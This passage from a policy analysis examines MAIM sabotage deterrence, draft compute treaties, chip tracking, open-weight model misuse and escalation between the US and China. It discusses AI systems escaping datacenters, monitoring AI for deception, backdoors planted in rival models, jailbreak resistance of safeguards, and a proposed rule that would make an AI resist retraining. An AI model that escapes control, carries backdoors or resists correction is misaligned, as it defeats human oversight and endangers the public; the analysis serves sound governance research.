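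They also happened during testing, when no company had announced anything like a full recursion. A rival watching only for automated AI research would have seen no reason to intervene beforehand. If a much more capable system escaped in the same way, the builder would lose control without crossing the red line.

### What the delay is for

If MAIM worked and no state attempted a recursion for ten years, a superintelligence would be no easier to control afterward unless people had used those years to learn how.

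The standoff could reduce the pressure to skimp on safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard for a recursion. Developers can alter a model's values and limit its abilities, for instance at hacking. They can cut the datacenter off from the outside world so that the AI can't copy itself elsewhere. They can also monitor the AI for deception, partly with other AI systems, and have people review its work as a last check. These safeguards use computing power that could otherwise speed up development, and human review slows machine research to human speed, so a state in a close race has a reason to skip the review. If every state expected sabotage for moving too fast, careful review would be less of a disadvantage, because rivals couldn't use the time to pull ahead.

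This is the basis of their hope for a later, slower recursion that several states would supervise together. Slowness is essential because it would give people time to inspect each generation before it designed the next. But the plan doesn't settle how the supervisors would know the risk was low. For that, researchers would need to produce something like the calculation that reassured Compton.

Scher and colleagues think a halt could last decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is that a research field has built a record, over years, of solving alignment problems. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough. They are also skeptical that AI could shorten the halt by doing the alignment research, because early systems might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

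A standoff that depends on sabotage may not last that long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If this continued for five years, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 400. Saboteurs might never find a project that small, though they could easily find one with 100,000 chips. Barnett and Scher, in their research agenda for MIRI, also think such a standoff is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and interfere with them, which may become harder.

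Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of losing control in several possible futures as moderate under mutual threats of sabotage, high under an American race for dominance or the present light regulation, and low under an internationally agreed halt. These are judgments by two researchers who favor a halt, but the ordering fits the rest of the evidence. Slowing a race is better than running it at full speed, and it still lets states keep moving toward a system they may not be able to control.

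### Earlier red lines on chips and computing power

The draft treaty shows what the earlier red lines MIRI prefers could involve. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large-scale training and research that makes training more efficient.

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with more than a hundredth of that amount. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The draft therefore covers far smaller chip clusters than the giant datacenters that states would watch under MAIM.

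Lines like these would solve much of the detection problem. An inspector can count chips without judging whether a company's research has become 1.9 or 2.1 times faster, or whether a model is secretly able to design its successor. They would also give other states more warning, because a government that broke the agreement would still have to train a dangerous model before it could start a recursion. Scher and colleagues admit that the warning might be short, since the chips would still exist. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but they judge this would cost too much.

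An agreement also suits evenly matched rivals better than a threat of sabotage does. Each would give up only a small chance of pulling ahead, and in return would be safer from the risk that the other loses control of a superintelligence. An agreement would not require either rival to be frightened enough to attack.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful abilities that more advanced AI could provide, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. People could keep using existing models, though, and the draft makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

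Earlier lines also make the problem of belief worse. A government would have to accept large, certain losses now to prevent a disaster it may not believe in, when the evidence for that disaster is weaker than it would be during a recursion. Scher and colleagues recognize that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and working up to the full agreement in stages.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. In that case, they say, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to begin with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, but to be able to disrupt a project if those fail. Both plans therefore include sabotage, though MAIM starts with it and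 might lead to agreements, while the draft treaty keeps it as a last resort for enforcing an existing agreement.

### Taking away the prize

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a different deterrent, punishment by the superintelligence itself. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who builds a superintelligence in breach of an agreement deserves to lose more than they gained by it. A superintelligence that shared human values would learn of this norm, probably from its training data, and could withhold rewards from its creators or even punish them.

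In the numerical example, this would reduce the builder's gain from success. If a controlled superintelligence were worth nothing to the state that cheated, a 10 percent chance of losing control would be reason enough not to build one, even without a threat of sabotage. The proposal also needs no inspectors, because the superintelligence would presumably find out how it came to exist.

The norm works only on builders who expect their AI to be both friendly and independent. A misaligned AI might ignore the norm, as Manheim acknowledges, and an AI that simply obeyed its creators would not punish them. Manheim answers that an AI that disregarded commitments would be untrustworthy, so building one would defeat its creators' own purposes. That argument is unlikely to persuade a government bent on dominance, which would want an obedient AI and would probably try to train it to ignore the norm.

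Manheim claims only that such a declaration would shift incentives slightly, and says it would not be enough to ensure safety. Even a slight shift could be worthwhile, since a declaration would require little of states. But it can only reinforce an existing agreement among states on what nobody may build, and no such agreement exists.

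## Preventing misuse by terrorists and pariah states

Sabotage deterrence offers little protection against terrorists, because they can do harm with an AI model that somebody else built and may have no AI project of their own for a state to disable. A pariah state might have such a project, but a great power could threaten that state without facing a comparable threat in return. The MAIM proposal therefore relies on nonproliferation against both, and deterrence also depends on nonproliferation working.

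### Terrorist groups and pariah states

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the terrorist threat with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. AI could give a similar group step-by-step help with designing a pathogen, finding the materials to make it and spreading it.

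A terrorist group would need a copy of a capable model and hardware to run it, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings on models with downloadable weights, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less. If the group ran its model in an apartment, a foreign intelligence service would have no datacenter or training run to sabotage. Police who found the group would arrest its members whether or not they were using AI.

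Threats of punishment may not deter terrorists, since some are willing to die. But terrorists do care whether an attack will succeed. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that they have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Deterrence by denial might therefore influence them. If AI models refuse to help and suppliers screen their customers, an attack with an engineered pathogen looks less likely to work, and the group may give up on it. A threat to sabotage AI projects would add nothing to the deterrence these safeguards provide.

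A pariah state has more to lose than a terrorist group. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but its government wants to survive. If it built a large datacenter, other states could find and attack the site. Destroying the datacenter would greatly reduce the danger of mass hacking, because running 100,000 hacking AIs at once takes a lot of chips. It would do less to stop the government from getting advice on a pathogen, which takes only a few chips that could be kept anywhere.

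The threat would also be one-sided, because a small pariah state probably couldn't stop an American project. The United States could therefore demand restraint without limiting its own work. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program fits a pariah state much better than it fits China, because Iran could not disable the American program in return.

Iran is also a discouraging precedent for deterrence, because the threat of preemption was not enough and the United States had to carry it out. Even a successful attack may only delay a determined government, as Stuxnet delayed Iran. Attacking a pariah state that already has nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, would be far more dangerous.

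ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that also distinguishes individuals from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state program, which other states have to deter. This is a difficulty for the MAIM proposal, which treats pariah states like terrorists. However, deterring a state weapons program need not involve AI projects, because a government considering a biological attack can expect retaliation whether or not AI helped to make the weapon.

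### Why MAIM depends on nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires destabilizing AI capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors". If an extremist faction acquired a large stock of chips and ignored every warning, other states would have to attack it. MAIM would then require repeated sabotage, although it is meant to make sabotage unnecessary.

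Rogue actors could also provoke conflict between the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to be harder to trace. If terrorists attacked an American datacenter when Washington already suspected Beijing of planning sabotage, the United States might blame China and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that deterrence works without attribution doesn't address this risk, because the danger is retaliation against the wrong country.

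MAIM therefore depends on keeping AI from rogue actors, but does not itself achieve this. It doesn't require keeping all AI from them, because a group with one downloaded model and a few chips can't build a superintelligence or upset the balance between great powers. The standoff could hold for years while terrorists used ordinary models to do serious harm.

### Tracking chips, securing weights and checking users

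A rogue actor can gain access to a dangerous AI by training one, stealing one, or getting a company's model to help. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures against each route.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, to keep terrorists and pariah states from training dangerous AI. A seller would apply for a license that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would compare the chips in each datacenter with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Satellites could reveal undeclared datacenters. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips, so that nobody could report them as scrap and resell them.

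The chips could help with enforcement. A chip can measure signal delays from several landmarks to locate itself to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually precise enough to identify the country it is in. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could disable a chip that crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its authorization. It could also allow a chip to connect only with approved chips, making it harder for smugglers to assemble a large cluster.

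These controls would make it very hard for terrorists to train a leading model, because computing power largely determines what a model can do. They would do much less to stop somebody from running a finished model, so the weights need protection too. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to employees who need it and vetting those employees more thoroughly, since some may want to publish weights for ideological reasons. They also suggest that companies announce hidden backdoors in their weights to make thieves afraid to use them, which might work even if the announcement were false.

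Terrorists could still try to use a model that a company offers to the public. Companies can train models to refuse requests that would help terrorists, and can scan requests and answers for dangerous material. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some systems had resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. They want governments to test such safeguards, and want developers to be presumed partly responsible if somebody uses their AI to cause a catastrophe.

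Refusals create a problem for legitimate scientists, because a virologist may ask the same questions as a terrorist. With identity checks, a company could give verified researchers access that it denied to anonymous accounts. It could also ban users who kept trying to defeat the safeguards, and they would have to get past the identity check to return.

None of these measures is reliable alone, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend using several at once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents tests by FAR.AI, finds that safeguards vary so much between models that terrorists refused by one could look for another that helps. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gains time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure more resilient. All of this would be worth doing even if no state threatened to sabotage another's AI.

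### The problem of published weights

While a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can fix the safeguards and ban abusive users. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and train the model further on virology papers. If someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the company can't recall the copies.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare releasing weights that could help people make weapons of mass destruction to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook". They think this may be much more dangerous than losing the weights to a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to create bioweapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of published models as a problem that all countries share an interest in managing. Its research priorities include making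 models reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities and tracing harmful models already in circulation.

Publishing weights also has benefits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts the argument that it lets more researchers audit models and find vulnerabilities, but concludes that published models favor attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, to help defend itself against a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

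Who is right depends on what the attacker targets. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient, while power and water systems may go years without repairs. Biology is worse for defenders, because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a pathogen. The case for publishing a model that is good at programming is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing one with expert knowledge of virology.

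Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models with the abilities of expert virologists. Even American policy falls short of this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of some closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not yet cover open ones.

### The danger in late 2026

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same general score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Epoch AI make similar comparisons for hacking ability.

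| Published model | Country | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | General | 93 days in December | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | General | 177 days in December | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

In a joint British and American test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

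That difference is less reassuring for misuse than for a monopoly of power. A state seeking dominance has to be far ahead of its rivals, whereas a terrorist needs only a model good enough to defeat a particular defense. A model six months behind the best may be good enough to attack a water plant whose software nobody has updated for years.

The lag does give defenders time to use better models to find and fix flaws. But a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Defenders also cannot count on a published model to refuse harmful requests. The Next Web describes a SaferAI test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with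 both peaceful and harmful uses.

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. UK AISI has found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI creates biological weapons") reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. The article also says that a drug-discovery AI run in reverse can generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to make and deliver it, and the article notes that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are adequate.

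Officials are increasingly worried about AI misuse. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Terrorism specialists tend to be more skeptical. The Combating Terrorism Center's article finds that many feared uses remain hypothetical, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important.

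The skeptics are probably right about most terrorists, but their evidence is less useful for judging the rare group that, like Aum, works unusually hard to make a weapon of mass destruction. A single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could do more harm than many ordinary attacks.

### Whether sabotage could help indirectly

Sabotage might still reduce misuse by delaying the most advanced AI and therefore the spread of dangerous skills. This is most plausible for skills that only an intelligence recursion would produce, such as designing weapons that no human scientist could. If MAIM prevented the recursion, there would be no such AI for anyone to leak or publish.

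The claim that MAIM would prevent misuse is much less plausible for the skills that worry officials now. MAIM does not target ordinary models, and slowing the leading company need not slow the companies that publish model weights. Suppose a publisher is six months behind and sabotage halts the leader for a year. If the publisher keeps up its usual pace, it will reach the leader's present level in six months, just as it would have without the sabotage. The attack delays the publisher only to the extent that the publisher learns from the leader, for instance by distillation. To delay misuse reliably, saboteurs would also have to attack publishers that were not seeking dominance.

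Alternatively, states could threaten a government that lets its companies publish dangerous weights. That government is a reasonable target because it could respond by changing its laws. But sabotage would have to come before publication, because afterward copies would be on computers around the world. To act in time, another state would need to find out what the model could do, which even its developer may not fully know, and then destroy every copy the company held. States could still threaten sanctions, but that would be ordinary punishment, and it would not stop an employee from leaking weights against the government's wishes.

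The United States would also find it hard to make this threat without restricting its own companies. Raschka notes that Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Ergo may be well below any sensible danger threshold, but American companies would have to observe the same threshold as Chinese ones. Since neither government wants terrorists to have an AI with an expert virologist's skills, an agreement between them seems more promising than mutual threats.

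States could also make expert virology and hacking skills red lines for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list both, alongside fully automated AI research, as abilities that should guide policy. But their proposed red line for virology covers only publishing a model with expert virology skills. A red line against having one would probably come too late, given UK AISI's findings, and would rule out models that could help with medicine. A state also can't credibly threaten every foreign company whose model matches its own companies' models in biology knowledge.

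Hacking is a somewhat better candidate, because Hendrycks allowed in the Lawfare podcast that some cyber capabilities might give a superpower reason for sabotage. But the reason would be fear of the other superpower. A state might attack a powerful hacking model that its rival kept secure and ignore a weaker one that anyone could download, even though the weaker one is the only one terrorists could get.

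### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

Multi-Sovereign MAIM is a proposed extension of MAIM that covers misuse as well as dangerous development. Participating states would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and move most advanced chips to a few monitored sites. AI research using more than a certain amount of computing power could take place only at those sites. States could use the resulting models for approved purposes on computers tracked by the organization, which would also monitor what the models did in the outside world.

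The organization could punish a government that broke the rules by restricting its access to AI. For a minor violation, the government would lose access to the most advanced models, and for a more serious one, it would lose access to all advanced models. In the gravest cases, it would lose access to general computing power as well. The harsher the penalty, the more members would have to vote for it.

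Member states would also have remote off-switches that they could use without the organization's approval. About 30 percent of members acting together could shut down a dangerous facility, although the threshold might be higher. In an organization of 50 members, 15 would be enough, so a great power could not protect its own project with a veto. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could attack the sites, which would be far from cities. This would also let states stop the organization itself if somebody took it over.

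The off-switches and the possibility of attack are still a form of deterrence, because a government planning a secret project would have to expect others to disable it. Most of the rest is closer to policing. Under the multi-sovereign version, states follow common rules, and an institution checks compliance and imposes graduated penalties, whereas under MAIM each rival decides for itself what is dangerous and acts on its own behalf. The clearest example of policing is how the multi-sovereign version handles misuse. If someone tries to use a monitored model to design a pathogen, the institution can block the request and withdraw access, whether or not that person feared punishment.

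Policing of this kind could address misuse that MAIM can't, but governments would have to give up far more control. The United States and China can threaten each other's AI projects without anybody's permission, whereas handing over most of their chips would require extraordinary trust. The organization's task would also grow, because it would have to supervise ever smaller clusters. The case for the plan assumes that better methods may increase what fixed hardware can do about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in two years.

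Even full participation would not prevent misuse of models that are already public. A terrorist group that downloaded GLM-5.3 in 2026 could keep running it on chips without an off-switch, no matter how the members voted.

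## Where guarding against one risk makes another worse

A company that secures its model against terrorists also makes it harder for a foreign government to find out whether the model is designing its own successor. Sabotage deterrence creates many such trade-offs, because it requires states to watch, disrupt and threaten each other's AI projects, and the threatened states will defend themselves. Measures that make a monopoly of power less likely can make a leak, an AI's escape or a war more likely.

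### Letting spies in and keeping thieves out

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their model weights against terrorists, but they call protection against a superpower implausible and destabilizing. A government that can't see into a rival's project may assume the worst about it. If it also can't disrupt the project by hacking, it may turn to something more violent.

Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security. With lower security, states could see more of each other's projects and their cyberattacks would be more likely to work, so they would have less need for missiles. Wildeford and Delaney mention that upholding MAIM could even involve deliberately making AI vulnerable to attack.

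This plan needs security that stops a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence. Hendrycks would treat North Korea like a terrorist group, but its hackers have stolen billions of dollars, and defenses weak enough to let China in may let North Korea in too. AI may also soon give amateurs the skills of professional hackers. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer, and that this will dramatically lower the barriers to cyberwarfare. Finally, once a foreign agency has copied a model's weights, the company can't protect that copy. Its safety depends on the agency's security and the loyalty of its staff.

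A more promising approach is to distinguish the information a spy needs from the files a thief would have to copy. Under MAIM, a rival has to learn whether a recursion is under way, but it doesn't need a copy of the model. Weights are also very large files. If they take up one terabyte and the datacenter limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take nearly four months, whereas an informant could report a recursion in one short message. Inspections could provide the same information more reliably, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope inspections will eventually supplement espionage.

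Sabotage is harder to separate from theft, because an attacker has to get into a project's computers to corrupt a training run, and the same flaw may let in a thief. A company that closes such flaws still can't stop a foreign state from cutting its power lines or bombing its datacenter. A project can therefore be visible to other states and secure against theft while remaining open to sabotage, but only by violent means. Delaney's suggestion of building datacenters in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, would at least reduce the number of people such an attack killed.

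### When a rival steals the model

Theft can itself be a form of sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford's article, Adam Khoja calls stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the capability gap between states. Delaney gives theft as one reason China might never need to attack. If China could keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead.

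*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

As a protection against monopoly, theft is much less dangerous than a missile strike. But it leaves the original project running and gives a second government the same model. For illustration, suppose that any government holding the model has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 5 percent chance of letting it leak to terrorists. If the risks are independent, a second holder raises the chance of at least one loss of control to

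1 − 0.9² = 19%,

and the chance of at least one leak to

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

The first result depends heavily on the risks being independent, and they may not be. Both governments hold the same model with the same hidden flaws, so whatever lets it escape from one could let it escape from the other. If they always lost control together, the risk would stay at 10 percent. But the thief's own risk could be higher than the developer's, because the thief would lack the developer's knowledge of how the model behaves and might rush to use the model. If the thief's risk were 20 percent and independent of the developer's, the combined risk would be 28 percent.

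The calculation for leaks is more reliable, because two governments with different staff and different computers will mostly fail for different reasons. A leak is also the failure that nobody can reverse, since published weights can't be recalled.

Theft may also balance power less than Khoja's comment implies. Delaney points out that China has fewer chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models. A superpower in a race needs enough hardware to run a great many copies of a model, but a terrorist group seeking advice on a pathogen needs only one copy and a few chips. Theft could therefore leave much of the danger of monopoly in place while nearly doubling the danger of a leak. If it did bring the two countries level, each would have less reason to interfere with the other, and the fear of losing control of AI might not be enough on its own to restrain either country.

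### Tampering with training

A saboteur who gets into a training run can tamper with the model as well as slow the run down. Delaney describes how China might insert malicious code that gives an American model a hidden backdoor. The United States might then be unable to trust the model with military work, the work that matters most for dominance.

Planting a backdoor in a rival's AI is a clever defense against monopoly, but a bad way to prevent loss of control. A builder that finds the tampering may go back to an earlier version and check its systems more carefully, which would probably make the project safer. If it misses the tampering, or finds it but carries on for fear of losing the race, it ends up with a powerful AI that is less reliable than the one it meant to build. The backdoor could also make misuse easier, since anyone who learned how to trigger it could exploit the model.

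Delaney adds that China could falsely claim to have planted a backdoor. This would put no new flaw in the model but might persuade a cautious government not to rely on it. Of the kinds of interference in the MAIM debate, this one seems the least likely to make an accident worse, but it would probably work only a few times before the other side stopped believing it.

Cruder sabotage can harm safety work even when safety work isn't the target. Engineers train models and test their safety on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Suppose a builder uses 80 percent of its chips for training and 20 percent for safety research, and an attack destroys a fifth of them. The builder could keep training at full speed by giving up its safety research. A builder that was racing before the attack would be strongly tempted to do that, especially if it thought the attacker was catching up.

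Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider how a standoff lasting years could affect the way states design their AI. Each state would want systems that can watch, resist and counter its rivals. Such systems would have more reason to seek power, and their designers would have more reason to encourage it, which could make a later loss of control more likely. They admit that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so the extra harm is uncertain, and they can't say whether it would outweigh the benefit of extra time for alignment research.

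### How the threatened state defends itself

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes how a state can try to avert attacks on an AGI project by protecting it, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring potential attackers. Hiding, hardening and dispersing the project are all forms of protection, but they differ in how they affect the risks of loss of control, misuse and monopoly of power.

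A state that hides its AI project for fear of sabotage makes its progress harder for other states to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on such observation, and that it is already harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The state also loses the benefit of outside criticism. METR could measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating because the company let METR's team in, but a secret government laboratory might admit nobody.

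Hardening a datacenter with strong walls and strict cybersecurity protects the model weights from theft, and cutting its outside connections gives an AI fewer ways to escape. But these measures also make it harder for other states to stop the project if it is heading for dominance or disaster.

Spreading an AI project across many sites makes it harder to destroy, but it also makes leaks more likely because more people have access to the weights. If something goes wrong, an AI running in dozens of places is also harder to shut down than one in a single building.

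A government can also protect its datacenters without altering them, by threatening massive retaliation against anyone who attacks. Khoja calls this "effective hardening" in his comment on Wildeford's article, and considers it plausible but destabilizing. Rivals can still see a recursion begin, but may not dare to interrupt it. According to Mueller, such threats are less convincing against cyberattacks, assassinations and other covert methods, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

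Some ways of reassuring rivals are safer than others. If a builder opens its research to inspectors, rivals can check both whether it is seeking dominance and whether it is starting a recursion. But sharing the technology itself has the same drawback as theft, because more governments would hold a model that they could lose control of or let leak.

Delaney describes a more unusual form of reassurance, in which the United States could write into the rules governing its AI that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to create a successor without this safeguard. If the rule worked, Beijing would have much less to fear from an American monopoly. But a developer keeps control of an AI partly by being able to retrain or replace it, and an AI that followed this rule would have to resist some attempts to do so. An engineer who found a serious fault in the safeguard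 might be unable to fix it. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept this constraint, and the safety risk alone would give it good reason to refuse.

MAIM's supporters would prefer states to keep their projects vulnerable. Khoja suggests that states might agree to concentrate their computing power and not harden it, or might threaten any project that tries to build a large datacenter underground. Concentration makes inspection and sabotage easier, but it also gives whoever runs the few remaining sites access to more computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM could concentrate power in this way and help a small group use AI to take over.

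### Attacking the leader that everyone can see

Sabotage is most likely to hit projects that are ahead and easy to observe, which are not necessarily the reckless ones. A company that publishes its safety tests and lets in independent evaluators gives foreign analysts a fairly good picture of its progress, while a more secretive company may attract less attention even if it takes greater risks. If transparency attracted attacks, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

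Suppose that a careful leader would have a 5 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and that a careless follower would have a 20 percent chance. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and only the first to finish matters, the overall risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Now suppose the follower sabotages the leader and reduces the leader's chance of finishing first to 40 percent. The overall risk rises to 14 percent. The attack has made a monopoly by the leader, whether the United States or China, less certain, but it has also made an escape more likely.

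The result reverses if the leader is the careless one. It could also improve if the follower took more care once it had more time. But the follower has the strongest motive for sabotage and is a poor judge of its own recklessness. A government that thinks its rival can't be trusted with superintelligence will usually still trust itself with it.

What the attacker does with its own AI therefore matters a lot. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. In the example, a joint slowdown would not give the careless follower the lead, but sabotage without a joint slowdown would make that outcome more likely.

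### From sabotage to war

In March 2025, about a week after the MAIM proposal appeared, RAND published a critical commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they argue that states would find it very hard to know when the danger from a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and misperceptions would become very likely. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

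Security measures that protect model weights from terrorists could make missile strikes between states more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became too secure for hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. A state might then fire on a datacenter where it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced AI, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. That rival might have nuclear weapons.

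Milder attacks can escalate too. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Beijing could not be certain that hacking an American datacenter would stay below that threshold.

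Later work is more reassuring about the likelihood of preventive war. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework of the factors that push states toward such an attack. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

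That second finding is awkward for MAIM, whose proponents justify it mainly by the fear of a foreign monopoly. A leading state with AGI could use the same hackers and missiles it kept ready to prevent such a monopoly to stop everyone else from catching up, and could describe its attack as a defense against a dangerous foreign project.

How likely war is also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the same research, describes a dilemma for government advisers. Persuading leaders that powerful AI will change the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but withholding this from them is hard to defend. The dilemma is especially difficult for supporters of MAIM. One of the policies Delaney lists to support MAIM is raising China's concern about the dangers of racing. A more frightened China would deter more credibly, but it would also be more likely to attack.

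Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, clear escalation ladders, verification and talks about red lines would make those attacks less likely. They maintain that without cooperative measures, escalation between rational states is unavoidable.

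They are right that someone who rejects MAIM because it could lead to war has to show that a race without it would be less likely to do so. But "unavoidable" is too strong, given the low odds that *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reports. A doctrine can also add dangers of its own. Governments that adopt MAIM will prepare attack plans, place hidden code in each other's networks and avoid some defenses they would otherwise have built. If relations then collapse over something unrelated, such as Taiwan, the plans and code will be ready for use and those defenses will be missing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't determine whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody else has settled the question.

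Delay can also reduce some risks while increasing others. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger of conflict comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. In the next chapter, Brundage argues that speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

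Both could be right, because Kreps is mostly concerned with war and Brundage largely with accidents and misuse. Suppose that states face a 2 percent chance each year of a war that starts with a misjudgment. If MAIM stretched an uncertain period from three years to ten, engineers would have more time to make AI safe, but the total risk of such a war would rise from about 6 percent to about 18 percent. Inspections would reduce this tension, since Kreps worries about ambiguity rather than slowness itself.

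A war would worsen the other dangers too. Governments at war would have less patience for safety testing and could hardly work together to keep AI from terrorists. War would also threaten the limited cooperation that now exists. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### Two alternatives from RAND

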